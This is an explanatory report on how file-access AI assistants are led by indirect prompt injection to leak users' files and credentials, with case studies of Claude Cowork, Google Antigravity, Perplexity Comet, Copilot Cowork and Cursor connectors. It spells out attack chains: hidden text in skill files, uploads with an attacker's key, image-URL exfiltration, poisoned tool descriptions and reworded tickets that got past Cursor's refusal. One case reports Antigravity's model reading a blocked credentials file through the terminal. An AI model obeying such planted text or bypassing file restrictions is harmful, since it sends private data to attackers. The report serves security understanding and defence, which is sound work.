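# Data theft from AI assistants with access to local files, and why prompt injection is hard to fix

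## How file-access assistants work and how hidden instructions reach them

An AI assistant with file access is a language model that a program runs in a loop, with tools for opening documents, running code and contacting other services on the user's behalf. Technical writing usually calls such a system an agent. Companies sell these assistants for ordinary office work, such as sorting a downloads folder, turning receipts into an expense report or drafting slides from scattered notes. Nearly all of that work involves reading things that other people wrote. A passage in a document, an email or a web page can steer the assistant into doing something its user never asked for, such as sending the user's files to a stranger if it has internet access. Security researchers call the steering *prompt injection* and the removal of the data *exfiltration*.

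Researchers have known about the weakness since 2022. Vendors have fixed many individual cases, but nobody has found a general fix. Anthropic, which trains the Claude models and sells one of the main assistants of this kind, concedes in *How we contain Claude across products* that defences inside the model will never be fully effective.

### The loop

A language model on its own takes in one text and returns another, so a filter on the input and output covers it, as Chu (2026) points out in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*. An agent has more to guard because it also keeps state from one turn to the next, carries out plans and changes things in the world through its tools. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle an agent follows to do this. Each step depends on the *context*,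 the single sequence of text that the model reads beforehand.

Suppose a user keeps twelve supplier invoices in a folder and asks an assistant to summarise them.

1. Before the user types anything, the context already holds the system prompt: text from the product's developer that lists the available tools and sets rules of conduct.
2. The program adds the user's request to the end of the context.
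3. The program sends the whole context to the model, and the model returns some text. Here the text takes the form of a tool call, a request to list the files in the folder, and the program carries it out.
4. The tool's result, twelve file names, goes onto the end of the context.
5. The program sends the longer context to the model again. This time the model returns a call to read the first invoice, whose contents join the context in their turn. The same thing happens for the other eleven, and perhaps for a short piece of code that adds up the totals.
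6. When the model returns a plain answer with no tool call in it, the loop stops and the user sees the summary.

The model has no direct access to the disk or the network. It only produces text, and the surrounding program acts on that text, so the vendor can enforce rules in that program. By the sixth step, however, the context is a single sequence containing the developer's rules, the user's request of perhaps ten words, and several thousand words written by twelve outside firms.

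That sequence does have some structure. Choi and colleagues describe how brackets, labels and quotation marks separate a tool call from its result, one record from the next, and one field of a record from another. They also divide the contents of a tool result by origin, into trusted and untrusted data. In an email, the sender's address and the message number are trusted because the mail service generates them, while the subject line and body are untrusted because anyone can write them. In the invoice folder, the size and date of each file are trusted because the file system supplies them, but the contents are untrusted because the supplier wrote them. The file name is quite possibly untrusted too, since people tend to save an attachment under the name it came with. The brackets, labels and quotation marks are all text as well, however, and language models do not reliably treat them as boundaries.

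### The parts around the model

A *connector* links an assistant to an outside service, such as a mailbox or a code repository, or to a program on the same computer. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for describing tools to a model. A user can inspect a local connector and keep it at a fixed version, but Anthropic warns that a hosted one can change its behaviour at any time after the user has approved it.

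A *skill* is a packaged set of instructions, sometimes with code, that the assistant loads for a particular kind of task, such as categorizing expenses by a company's rules. Anthropic calls a package that installs connectors and skills together a *plugin*. An *instruction file*, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, sits in a folder, and the assistant reads it as guidance when it opens that folder. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, has "folder instructions" that serve the same purpose, and the assistant can rewrite them during a session. This is convenient for users with settled habits, but it also gives attackers a place to leave text for later sessions, because whatever gets into an instruction file or a product's memory returns to the context each time the assistant starts.

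Other parts restrict what the assistant can do. A *sandbox* enforces limits on the files, programs and network that the assistant's code can reach. In the invoice task, a sandbox might let the code that adds up the totals open the invoice folder and nothing else on the disk. *Egress control* restricts which outside addresses that code may contact, often through an *allowlist* of approved domains. An *approval prompt* asks the user to allow one action, such as sending an email. Because people tire of these prompts, vendors increasingly replace the user's approval with an *action classifier*, a model that allows or blocks actions.

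Cowork shows how these last two trade off. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* describes three modes. In Manual mode, the assistant pauses for approval before it acts. In Auto mode, an automated check reviews most actions, and the user hears about only some of them. Skip mode drops the automated check and nearly all questions to the user. A user can also set individual connector tools to run always, never or only on request. In Auto mode, a tool set to "Always allow" runs without the automated check unless its connector marks it as destructive. Someone who once clicked "Always allow" for an email tool has therefore removed most later checks on that tool, and may well have forgotten doing so.

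### What the products can reach in late 2026

The term "desktop assistant" is now a little misleading, because the large vendors run most of the work on their own servers and access the user's computer when a task requires it.

Claude Cowork made that move in 2026. Its first version ran on the user's desktop inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own file system, and could access only the workspace folder the user had selected. Cowork now runs code in an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers, and only some tasks from before 6 October still run locally. When a task needs a local file, the assistant fetches it through the Claude Desktop app, which must be open. It can read and write only in folders the user has connected. It can also work in a browser, use connectors, and run scheduled tasks while the user's computer is off.

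Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's product for business customers, is more cloud-based. It became generally available in June 2026. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026) describes a service that works on a company's Microsoft 365 data, takes plugins from outside firms and, in a preview programme, browses the web through Edge on the user's own machine. An administrator has to switch it on. Directions on Microsoft (2026) says it works across email, meetings, files, Teams and the Office applications, and pauses for the user's approval before it acts. The private data at risk is mainly whatever the employee can open at work, which in many firms is far more than the contents of one laptop.

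On 29 September 2026, OpenAI launched Dots, always-on assistants that each have their own cloud computer. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, reported that a dot could reach more than 4,000 apps through plugins and could work directly on its owner's laptop if the owner allowed it. Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots*, found that a new dot could not access the files on his Mac until he gave it permission. It could then use the Mac as well as its cloud computer, but only one Mac at a time and only with the ChatGPT app open there. OpenAI extended Dots to its cheaper Plus plan worldwide on 2 December (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's separate mode for delegated tasks, can also reach local files, apps and browsers when it runs on the desktop. TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?*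 lists three permission levels: default, auto-review and full access. At the default level, the assistant can edit files only in its own workspace.

Running the code in the cloud protects the user's computer, because a faulty script damages only a disposable machine. This does much less to keep documents private, since the invoices still have to go to the server for the model to read them, and a mailbox connector works just as well from there. Anthropic tells its customers that isolation "doesn't change what Claude can read or do through the access you've granted." The risk of data theft therefore depends more on what the assistant can read and where it can send data than on where it runs.

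### Injection, direct and indirect, and jailbreaking

The software developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022. He took the name from SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form ends up running as a database command (Willison, 2025, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*). Both attacks exploit a program that mixes trusted and untrusted text in one string. *Not What You've Signed Up For* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) gave the name "indirect prompt injection" to the form that matters most for file-access assistants. The paper pointed out that an attacker can leave text where an application will fetch it, without ever talking to the model.

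Indirect prompt injection is prompt injection that arrives in content the assistant reads. One of the twelve invoices might contain a paragraph written for the assistant, placed below the line items or set in type too small to notice. When the user asks for a summary, the fifth step of the loop copies that paragraph into the context, and the model may act on it. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) illustrates the same sequence with a website instead of an invoice.

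Choi and colleagues put this in a compact notation. Let $I$ stand for the instructions in the context, $D_T$ for the trusted data, $D_U$ for the untrusted data and $D_A$ for the attacker's text, with $\|$ meaning that one piece of text sits inside or alongside another. The attacker can only ever place $D_A$ within $D_U$. The attack succeeds when

$$LLM(I, (D_T, D_U \| D_A)) \approx LLM(I \| D_A, (D_T, D_U)),$$

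that is, when the model's output is almost the same as if the attacker's text had stood among the instructions.

They then add a second possibility, which they call agent data injection:

$$LLM(I, (D_T, D_U \| D_A)) \approx LLM(I, (D_T \| D_A, D_U)).$$

In agent data injection, the attacker's text imitates trusted data instead of giving orders. A passage in an invoice could mimic the punctuation that separates records, so that the model mistakes what follows for a separate file or for the result of a check that never ran. The assistant still does what the user asked, but it relies on forged information. In tests by Choi and colleagues, the strongest defences held ordinary instruction injection to between 0 and 0.7 per cent of cases, while agent data injection succeeded in up to half. Describing prompt injection only as "hidden commands" is therefore too narrow, since in both forms an attacker's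 text makes the model act against the user's wishes.

*Direct* prompt injection reaches the model through the user's own message. Users can attack themselves this way without realising it, because people often paste in text from somewhere else. In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher sent an employee a friendly email asking for help with running a ready-made prompt. Its routine setup steps included an instruction to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. The employee ran it. In 25 repetitions, the assistant completed the theft 24 times. Anthropic observes that its defences inside the model depend heavily on what the user appears to want, and here the user appeared to want the credentials sent. The company adds that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same.

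People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get the model to break its vendor's rules, for example by producing text that the vendor forbids. In prompt injection, the user is the victim. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", complains that many people now take it to mean typing trick prompts into a chatbot. The distinction matters in practice because a model could refuse every forbidden request and still forward someone's invoices to a stranger. Forwarding invoices is an ordinary task for an assistant, and it is harmful in this case only because the wrong person asked for it.

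### What the attacker controls

Security researchers begin from a *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker can and cannot do. The usual one for indirect injection gives the attacker little power. In Choi and colleagues' version, the attacker can only write content that the assistant will later retrieve, such as an email, a review or a comment, and has no access to the system prompt or the user's request. The assistant, its tools and the services behind them all work as their makers intended. The researchers also assume that the attacker knows how the assistant lays out its data, arguing that outsiders can recover the format.

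In the invoice folder example, anyone who can get an invoice into the folder can attempt the attack, without a password or malicious software on the machine. They cannot see the conversation and may not know what else the folder holds, but they can tell the assistant to collect everything nearby. They have to wait until the user asks for something that makes the assistant open the file, and the attack may still fail because the same model can respond differently to the same text. However, sending an invoice costs almost nothing, and the attacker can send the same one to thousands of firms.

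Conventional defences detect very little of this. A virus scanner looks for harmful code, and an invoice with an extra paragraph of English contains none. Anthropic makes the same point about connectors. A connector to GitHub, the code-hosting site, can pass every malware check and still deliver a poisoned document into the context, because auditing the connector doesn't check the data that flows through it. The logs don't help much afterwards either, because they record a theft caused by injected text as an authorised request that succeeded.

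Some real attackers have more power than this threat model assumes. The phishing email in Anthropic's exercise reached the user's own prompt. The maker of a hostile plugin has even more power, because tool descriptions usually sit in the system prompt alongside the developer's rules. Chu gives the example of a malicious MCP server that looks like a legitimate tool provider and hides its instructions in those descriptions. The threat model is still useful as a minimum test, because if an assistant leaks files to an attacker who controls only the text of one document, stronger attackers will have little difficulty getting them.

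### The lethal trifecta

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a rule of thumb for judging when an injected instruction can lead to data theft. The trifecta is an assistant's access to private data, its exposure to untrusted content, and its ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out. He argues that an attacker can easily trick an assistant with all three into handing over what it can read.

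The invoice task includes the first two from the start. The private data is the prices, bank details and customer names in the folder, plus anything else the assistant can open, such as neighbouring folders or a connected mailbox. The invoices are also the untrusted content, since outsiders wrote them. Because files can be both private and untrusted, the advice to "only connect folders you trust" is harder to follow than it sounds. The user trusts the folder they made but did not write the files in it.

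Whether theft is possible then depends on the third capability, sending data out, and people tend to underestimate how many ways to do this they have enabled. Email connectors and code with network access are obvious ones. But Willison notes that any web request will work, even one that only loads an image, because the requested address can contain stolen text. A link in the finished summary can also send data out if the user clicks it. An allowlist limits these routes but doesn't necessarily close them. In one demonstrated theft from Claude Cowork, the files left through Anthropic's own address, which was on the allowlist.

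Removing any one capability limits what the attacker can achieve. If the assistant cannot send anything out, the poisoned invoice can still corrupt the summary, perhaps by replacing a supplier's bank details with the attacker's, but it cannot leak the other eleven invoices. The trifecta is a test for data theft, not for every kind of harm. An assistant that sees only the poisoned invoice has nothing worth stealing, and one that reads only files the user personally wrote gives the attacker nowhere to plant instructions. OpenAI partly applies this idea to Dots. Riley reported that when a dot looks for ways to help without a task from its owner, its connections to the owner's apps are read-only, so it cannot send messages through them.

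By June 2025 Willison had listed fourteen cases of this kind of theft in well-known products, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator in February 2025, and three more from the weeks before he wrote. Vendors had fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the way the data got out without changing the model. That works when one company designs the whole product, but less well when users assemble their own from connectors, because each part may be harmless alone and no vendor has checked the combination. Willison advised such users to avoid the combination altogether. This is hard to do with the assistants of late 2026, because people buy them largely to read their files, look things up on the web and send off the results.

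## Demonstrated file leaks from desktop assistants

The theft of files from Claude Cowork is unusually well documented. The files left through Anthropic's own servers, which Cowork has to contact to work. Outside researchers demonstrated this route in two Anthropic products, and Anthropic later published an account of how the files got out. Researchers have also taken files or passwords from assistants made by Google, Perplexity and Microsoft, by a different route in each product.

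### Claude Cowork and the upload route

By October 2025, Anthropic had given the code environment in its Claude chat product limited network access. By default, code there could contact only a short list of approved domains, mostly sites from which programmers download software packages. The first entry on the list was the address of Anthropic's own API, the interface through which other programs use the company's services. Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, noticed this entry and described what he found in *Claude Pirate*, a post on the blog Embrace The Red.

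Anthropic's interface includes a Files API, which stores files in a customer's account. Each request contains a secret key that identifies the account. Claude's network rule checked a request's destination but not whose key it contained. If a hostile document supplied the attacker's key and Claude followed its instructions to upload something, the upload would go to an approved address and end up in the attacker's account.

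In Rehberger's demonstration, a user asked Claude to summarise such a document. Claude used its then-new memory feature to retrieve the user's most recent conversation, saved it to a file and uploaded the file. According to Anthropic's documentation, each upload could hold up to 30 megabytes, and an attacker could make more than one. The attack worked on Rehberger's first try, then failed for a long while because Claude treated the readable key in the document as suspicious and refused to continue. He got it working again by rewriting the document.

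Anthropic closed Rehberger's report within an hour as out of scope, then reversed that decision five days later. He had suggested fixing the flaw by having the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. Anthropic had not fixed the flaw when it launched Cowork in January 2026. At launch, Cowork was a research preview in the macOS desktop app for subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month (Willison, 2026).

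Two days after the launch, the security company PromptArmor showed that the route also worked in Cowork. Its *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes the theft step by step.

1. The user connects Cowork to a folder of confidential property documents, including appraisals and loan estimates.
2. The user uploads a Word document of the kind people share on online forums. It looks like a skill for analysing property files, but it also contains a passage in tiny white type that a person would not see.
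3. The user asks Cowork to analyse the folder with the new skill. Cowork opens the document, and the concealed passage enters the context with the rest.
4. Cowork follows the passage and uploads the largest file it can find, using the attacker's key. The virtual machine blocks requests to almost all outside domains but lets this one through.
5. The file appears in the attacker's account, where the attacker can open a chat with Claude and ask questions about it.

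Cowork did not ask for approval at any point. The stolen file was a loan estimate with financial figures and parts of Social Security numbers. PromptArmor's demonstration went further than Rehberger's, which had taken a chat history, because it took data from a folder on the user's own computer.

PromptArmor ran this chain with Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It then tested Claude Opus 4.5, which resists injection better, in a different scenario. A user developing an AI tool uploaded a hostile integration guide, and Opus sent customer records to the attacker's account. Choosing the stronger model was therefore not enough to prevent the theft, but PromptArmor doesn't give the number of attempts for either model, so the results don't show how much harder Opus was to fool.

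Within days, Anthropic said it planned to change Cowork's virtual machine (Apostol, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*). The company's engineering account of May 2026 confirms the mechanism and describes the fix. Anthropic put a proxy, a program that relays network traffic, inside the virtual machine to intercept everything addressed to its API. The proxy passes a request only if it carries the token that Anthropic issued to that session, so an upload with an attacker's key fails. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. The check has to run inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't tell a request from Cowork apart from one from any other customer.

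This is close to what Rehberger had proposed. It works even if the concealed passage gets the model to attempt the upload, because the upload fails with an error. But the new proxy checks only traffic to Anthropic, and Rehberger suspected in October that other domains on the default list would allow a similar attack. The published description also covers Cowork as it was before most of its work moved to Anthropic's servers.

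Ordinary Claude chat also leaked personal data in 2026, through a tool for reading web pages. Anthropic had limited the tool to addresses that the user typed or a search returned, so that the model could not write private data into an address it made up. Willison (2026), in *45 posts tagged "exfiltration-attacks"*, reported in July that the tool would also follow links on pages it had already opened. A researcher, Ayush Paul, used this exception to build a site where the sequence of links Claude followed revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following such links. Paul took no files, but the case illustrates how an attacker can extract private data even when the model cannot open addresses it makes up.

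### Google Antigravity: protected credentials and a default allowlist

Two months before the Cowork report, PromptArmor found a comparable gap in the allowlist of Antigravity, Google's code editor, in which the Gemini model writes and runs programs. In PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, a developer wants to add an Oracle payments feature to an application and gives Antigravity a link to an online guide. A passage in one-point type halfway down the guide describes a fictitious tool for helping the developer understand the code and contains a request for some code samples and the project's cloud credentials.

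Those credentials were in a file that Antigravity's default settings barred the assistant from reading, but the restriction applied only to its normal file-reading tool. When that tool was blocked, the model read the file through the terminal instead. It found this workaround on its own, since the condensed copy of the hidden passage that Willison reprints only says which file the credentials are in.

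To send the credentials out, the assistant built a web address containing them and code samples, then started a second assistant, which operates a browser, to visit that address. Antigravity has an allowlist for this browser, but the default list included webhook.site, a service where anyone can create an address and read every request sent to it. The attacker could therefore read the credentials and code samples in the request log.

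PromptArmor accepted the recommended settings during installation, which let the model decide when to ask for human review. This attack requires the browser feature to be switched on, but PromptArmor says it found three more leaks that do not. Rehberger found five security flaws in Antigravity in the same month. Google had built Antigravity on code licensed from another editor, Windsurf. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* explains that Rehberger had reported flaws to Windsurf in May 2025 and found them still there.

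None of these reports mentions a fix. PromptArmor published without first reporting the flaw to Google because Google already listed data theft through injected text as a known issue it was working on. 0DIN's *Faking the Pipeline Data Exfiltration in Google Antigravity* describes another way to get data out of the same editor. The assistant displayed an image in the chat, loading it from an address that contained a key the researchers had planted.

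### Perplexity's Comet: local files after a calendar invitation

Comet is a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, with a built-in assistant that reads pages, clicks and fills in forms. The assistant could open local files without the user connecting a folder, because any browser can open files on its computer through addresses that begin with "file://" instead of "https://". This is harmless in an ordinary browser, where only the user enters such addresses, but Comet's assistant could also enter them whenever a task seemed to require it.

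Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser* describes how researchers exploited this. They set up one Google account for the attacker and one for the victim, then sent a calendar invitation from the attacker's account to the victim's. The invitation opened with believable details of a job interview, followed by a long run of blank lines and then instructions for the assistant.

When the victim asked Comet to accept the meeting, the assistant read its whole description and went to a website that the researchers controlled. Further instructions there led it to browse the computer's folders and open a particular file, which contained dummy credentials. The assistant added the credentials to a web address on the researchers' server and loaded that page, which recorded them in the server's log. Comet displayed a warning in one run, but only after it had sent the data, and displayed none in another run that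 took place in the background.

Zenity Labs calls the technique "intent collision" because the model merges the user's request and the attacker's instructions into a single plan. Part of the invitation also imitated a button on the page, and the assistant treated it as real, which fits what Choi and colleagues call agent data injection.

Zenity Labs reported the problem on 22 October 2025, and Perplexity issued a fix on 23 January 2026. Four days later, Zenity Labs found that the fix blocked the address used in the demonstration but a variant of that address still opened local folders. Perplexity issued a second patch on 11 February, and Zenity Labs confirmed two days later that it worked, 114 days after the first report. Public disclosure followed in early March.

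The final version is a rule in the browser's code that stops the assistant from opening local files, whatever text it has read. Users can still open them. Perplexity also made the assistant ask for confirmation more often, which Zenity Labs regards as a softer protection. The rule covers only local files. Underhill (2026), in *Perplexity Comet Browser Bug Leaks Local Files via AI Prompt Injection*, notes that the assistant might be able to search a password manager the user had left unlocked, and a ban on local addresses would not by itself prevent that.

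### Microsoft Copilot Cowork: images in a message to the user

In the Copilot Cowork case, the assistant writes a message to its own user, and the user's messaging program, rather than the assistant, contacts the attacker.

PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, from May 2026, describes an attack that again begins with a skill file the user found online and uploaded. When the user later asks for a recap of the week's work, Copilot Cowork loads the skill. The attacker wrote five of the file's 81 lines, claiming that a service exists for adding document previews to the recap.

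To make the previews, the assistant collects a download link for each recent file. These links are "pre-authenticated", so anyone who has one can download the file without signing in. The assistant then writes the user a Teams message containing images, with a download link in each image's address. When the user opens the message, Teams tries to load the images from the attacker's server and in doing so sends it the links, which the attacker can use to download the files. This works for files of any size because each image address contains only a link to the file.

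Copilot Cowork asks for permission before it sends an email or posts in Teams, according to Microsoft's *Use Cowork*, but PromptArmor found that it sent messages to the user's own account without asking. Users would have had trouble finding the problem because Copilot Cowork's record of its actions never displayed the hostile part of the message.

The attack worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials, however the user worded the request, as long as it triggered the skill. At first, the product chose automatically between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. PromptArmor then selected Opus 4.7, the more advanced model, and used the same injected text. Opus searched more thoroughly and leaked more, including every document from that week's earlier Copilot Cowork sessions.

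People schedule jobs like weekly recaps, and Copilot Cowork can run them unattended. The leak could then repeat every week, although the user would still have to open each message.

PromptArmor treats the problem as a design flaw rather than a single bug, and it names no fix from Microsoft. Its *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026) describes a workaround in which administrators block downloads from sensitive SharePoint sites. The assistant can still use the documents there but cannot obtain a download link. However, employees can then view those documents only in a browser, not in the desktop versions of Word or Excel.

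That autumn, images could still leak data from a related Microsoft product. On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three leaks from Microsoft 365 Copilot that Simonovich and his colleagues at the network security company Cato Networks had found. All three start with an email that the victim doesn't have to open, because Copilot retrieves it when the victim asks for something else. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the data left through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code. Microsoft patched all three between 17 September and 15 November.

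### The four cases side by side

| Product and date | Entry point | Data reached | Exit | What the user did | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Antigravity, November 2025 | Hidden text in an online guide | Cloud credentials and code samples | Web address on a domain approved by default | Gave the assistant the guide's address | None named; Google lists the problem as a known issue |
| Claude Cowork, January 2026 | Word document posing as a skill | A loan estimate in the connected folder | Upload to the attacker's account at Anthropic | Uploaded the document and asked for an analysis | Proxy accepts only the session's own token |
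| Perplexity Comet, March 2026 | Calendar invitation | A file of dummy credentials on the computer | Web address on the attacker's server | Asked the assistant to accept the meeting | Assistant can no longer open local addresses, after a first patch failed |
| Microsoft Copilot Cowork, May 2026 | Skill file | Download links to files in OneDrive and SharePoint | Images in a Teams message | Uploaded the skill, asked for a recap and opened the message | None named; administrators can block downloads |

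Every action in the user-action column is ordinary office behaviour. Zenity Labs and Cato both call their attacks "zero-click", which is true in that the victim never clicks on anything hostile. The victim must still ask the assistant for something, which people who have such an assistant routinely do.

The entry points differ in how many people an attacker could reach. An attacker can send a calendar invitation or an email to anyone whose address they have, but a poisoned skill or guide works only if someone finds it, trusts it and gives it to the assistant. PromptArmor says that its attacks do not depend on the source of the injected text, and lists web pages and connectors as alternatives. This is plausible, because text from any source ends up in the same context. But PromptArmor demonstrated its Cowork attacks only with files that the user had uploaded, and a model may be more likely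 to follow instructions in a skill, which is meant to contain them, than instructions in a stranger's email.

The two vendor fixes in the table restrict different parts of Willison's trifecta. Anthropic closed one way of sending data out of Cowork, and Perplexity blocked Comet's access to one kind of private data. Both fixes work even if the model fails to recognise an attack, but they don't make it less likely to follow instructions hidden in the next invitation or document. An attacker who finds another way to send data out of Cowork, or other data worth stealing in Comet, could still exploit that weakness.

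### What case reports can establish

These reports are strong evidence that such leaks are possible, since a single success is enough to prove it. They concern products that people were already using, in two cases only days after release. Confirmation from the vendors varies. Anthropic published its own account of the Cowork theft, and Perplexity reproduced the Comet attack and classed it as critical. Google acknowledges the general problem in Antigravity, but not the specific attack chain PromptArmor reported. The Copilot Cowork report cites no confirmation from Microsoft.

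The reports give much less evidence of how often such an attack would work. Of the four, only the Copilot Cowork report gives a count, with five successes in five trials. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, that result is compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 48 to 100 per cent. This range applies only to one finished piece of text, in one product, in the month of the test.

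Researchers usually go through many failed attempts before they finish the attack text, and they do not count the failures. Rehberger mentions a long stretch of refusals. Zenity Labs says it kept revising its invitation against different user requests until it worked reliably. *When Your AI Assistant Follows the Wrong Instructions* (Heil, 2026) summarises a conference talk about a later attack on Copilot Cowork, in which the attacker already had access to the victim's OneDrive and altered a skill there. The speaker said that it took a lot of trial and error to produce a working version, and that the attack had worked for roughly two months.

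Those failures aren't very reassuring, because an attacker can make them all on a private account, as Zenity Labs did, and send the victim only the version that works. They matter for estimating how many attackers would bother, and how soon a successful text would stop working when the vendor changes the model or the product. Case reports don't contain the numbers for either estimate.

These demonstrations are also a poor basis for comparing vendors, because researchers rarely publish attacks that fail. Four leaks from four companies' products could mean that nearly every assistant leaks, or that researchers tested many assistants and reported only the weak ones. Controlled tests allow a better comparison because they run the same attacks against several models and also count the attacks that fail.

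Most of those who demonstrated these leaks sell security products. PromptArmor monitors the AI products, skills and connectors that businesses use, and advertises this service below each of its reports. Zenity sells security for AI agents, and Cato sells AI security among other network products. Rehberger, whom Willison describes as independent, is the exception. A commercial interest doesn't make a demonstration false, and Rehberger found the route used in PromptArmor's best-known case before PromptArmor did. But commercial interests probably affect which results get published and how alarming they sound. Zenity Labs' summary, for example, describes the Comet attack as "bypassing all security controls", although the demonstration consisted of stealing a planted file from a test account.

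These demonstrations targeted the researchers' own accounts or invented people, and the reports do not identify anyone who lost real data. Cato says it knows of no real attacks that used its three routes, but this is weak reassurance because such thefts leave little trace in the logs.

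## Demonstrated leaks through plugins, connectors and instruction files

The Claude Cowork theft began with a Word document posing as a skill, and the Copilot Cowork theft began with an actual skill file. People find skills, connectors and plugins online and often install them without much inspection. Any of these add-ons may contain hostile code, which can steal files directly like any other malicious program. It may also bring hostile text into the context that causes the assistant to steal the files. Anthropic's business customers often ask how to secure their MCP connections, and the company answers that both risks come with every outside resource an assistant receives.

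PromptArmor built a plugin for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, that combined a *hook* with injected text. A hook is a command that Claude Code runs automatically at a set moment, such as the start of a session. This one disabled the protection that approval prompts normally give, and the injected text then led the assistant to send out the user's files. A hostile plugin like this is easy to advertise because at least one public registry finds and lists new plugins automatically.

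Companies have long guarded against hostile code by reading the source, verifying the publisher's signature and locking the version so that nothing changes without another review. These checks don't cover the text that a connector fetches later, such as an email that hadn't been written when the review took place. Anthropic therefore recommends scanning tool results as rigorously as web pages before they enter the context, although this slows the assistant down and misses some attacks.

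Agreeing to install a plugin also permits more than most users realise. According to Red Hat (2026), every component of a Claude Code plugin has all of the user's permissions and runs without a sandbox. A skill may invoke a command, which calls a script, which contacts a connector, and the user has not agreed to any of these steps individually.

### A support ticket and a calendar event

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in assistant. Many developers connect it to Jira, where teams track bugs and other work as tickets. Many companies set up Jira, which looks like an internal system, to copy in tickets from a customer-support service such as Zendesk, where anyone can create a ticket by sending an email. A stranger's email can therefore reach a developer's assistant through two legitimate programs and a legitimate connector.

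Marina Simakov tested this route in Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, dated 1 August 2025 by Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025). Her first ticket openly asked for the API keys in the developer's code repository. When she asked Cursor to handle it, Cursor declined on security grounds. She then reworded the ticket to avoid the term "API key", and Cursor found an access token in the repository and leaked it. She writes that the assistant can send out such a secret by putting it in a web address or by posting it as a comment on the ticket, which some companies' systems would copy back to the support service.

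A second test targeted files outside the repository. Simakov stored dummy credentials for Amazon's cloud service on her computer and switched on a Cursor setting called External-File Protection, which did not stop the assistant from reading them. Cursor rejected several tickets before a disguised request worked. Cursor then found the credentials and prepared a web request containing them. The request was not sent because Simakov had turned off the mode in which Cursor acts without asking, so this test, unlike the first, did not leak data.

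Cursor's developers replied within three days that they knew of the problem. They advised users to review each connector before installing it and to use only connectors that access trusted content. Reviewing the Jira connector would not have helped, because it worked as intended. The advice about trusted content is sounder, but to follow it a developer must know where the company's tickets come from, and may not know if someone in another department linked Jira to the support desk.

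The second connector case involves Claude Desktop extensions, which are local connectors that users install in Anthropic's desktop app with one click. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* points out that they run with full access to the computer, unlike the browser extensions they resemble, which run in a sandbox. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* dates LayerX's report to 9 February 2026.

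LayerX, a browser security company, created a Google Calendar event with a bland title and two plain, unconcealed instructions to download some code and run it. The user asked Claude to check the latest calendar events and "take care of it for me". Claude read the event through the calendar connector and passed the instructions to another extension that could run programs, and the code ran without any request for confirmation.

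LayerX showed that an outsider could run code on a user's computer, but it did not steal a file. Stealing one would have been a small further step, because the code could read whatever the user could. The attack needs two add-ons, one that reads text from outsiders and one that can run programs. LayerX counts more than 10,000 active users and 50 extensions as affected, but these figures don't show how many of those users had both kinds of add-on installed.

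LayerX gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and reported that Anthropic had decided not to fix it. The two companies disagree about who is responsible for the risk of combining extensions. LayerX argues that calendar data should never reach a tool that runs code unless the user has explicitly agreed at least once. In its engineering account from May, Anthropic compares local connectors to any other software a person might install, and leaves administrators to decide which ones to allow. Anthropic also moved local connectors out of Cowork's virtual machine, partly because some need to work with databases and other programs on the computer itself. But an administrator who assessed the two extensions in LayerX's example separately could reasonably have approved both, because neither was malicious.

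### Hostile tool descriptions

A connector gives the model a description of each tool it offers, explaining when and how to use it. Users usually see only a short version or the tool's name. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) demonstrated how the maker of a hostile connector can exploit the full description.

Invariant Labs, which sells security tools for AI agents, wrote a tool that adds two numbers. In the tool's description, the company wrote that the tool would work only if the model first read two files and supplied their contents as a third input, labelled as a side note. One file held the settings for the user's other connectors, which often include passwords, and the other held a private key for logging in to remote computers. The company also included an instruction to distract the user with an explanation of arithmetic. When the researchers asked Cursor to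 add two numbers, it read both files and sent their contents to the connector. Cursor asked for approval first, but its dialogue did not display the stolen key.

Calling the tool delivers the files to the attacker, so this attack needs no web request or email. A hostile connector supplies two parts of Willison's trifecta, untrusted content and a way to send data out, so the user only has to provide the third, private data.

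In a second experiment, the hostile tool did not have to run. Invariant Labs connected Cursor to both the hostile connector and a trustworthy one for sending email. The adding tool's description now contained a false statement that, for technical reasons, all emails had to go to a particular address. Cursor then sent the user's emails to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient. This attack, which Invariant Labs calls "shadowing", is hard to trace because the session record lists only the trusted email tool, and the wrong address appears only in the details of the call.

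Invariant Labs tested only Cursor and published no success rate. It expected the attack to work in any program that neither checks tool descriptions nor displays them in full.

### Instruction files that record a developer's work

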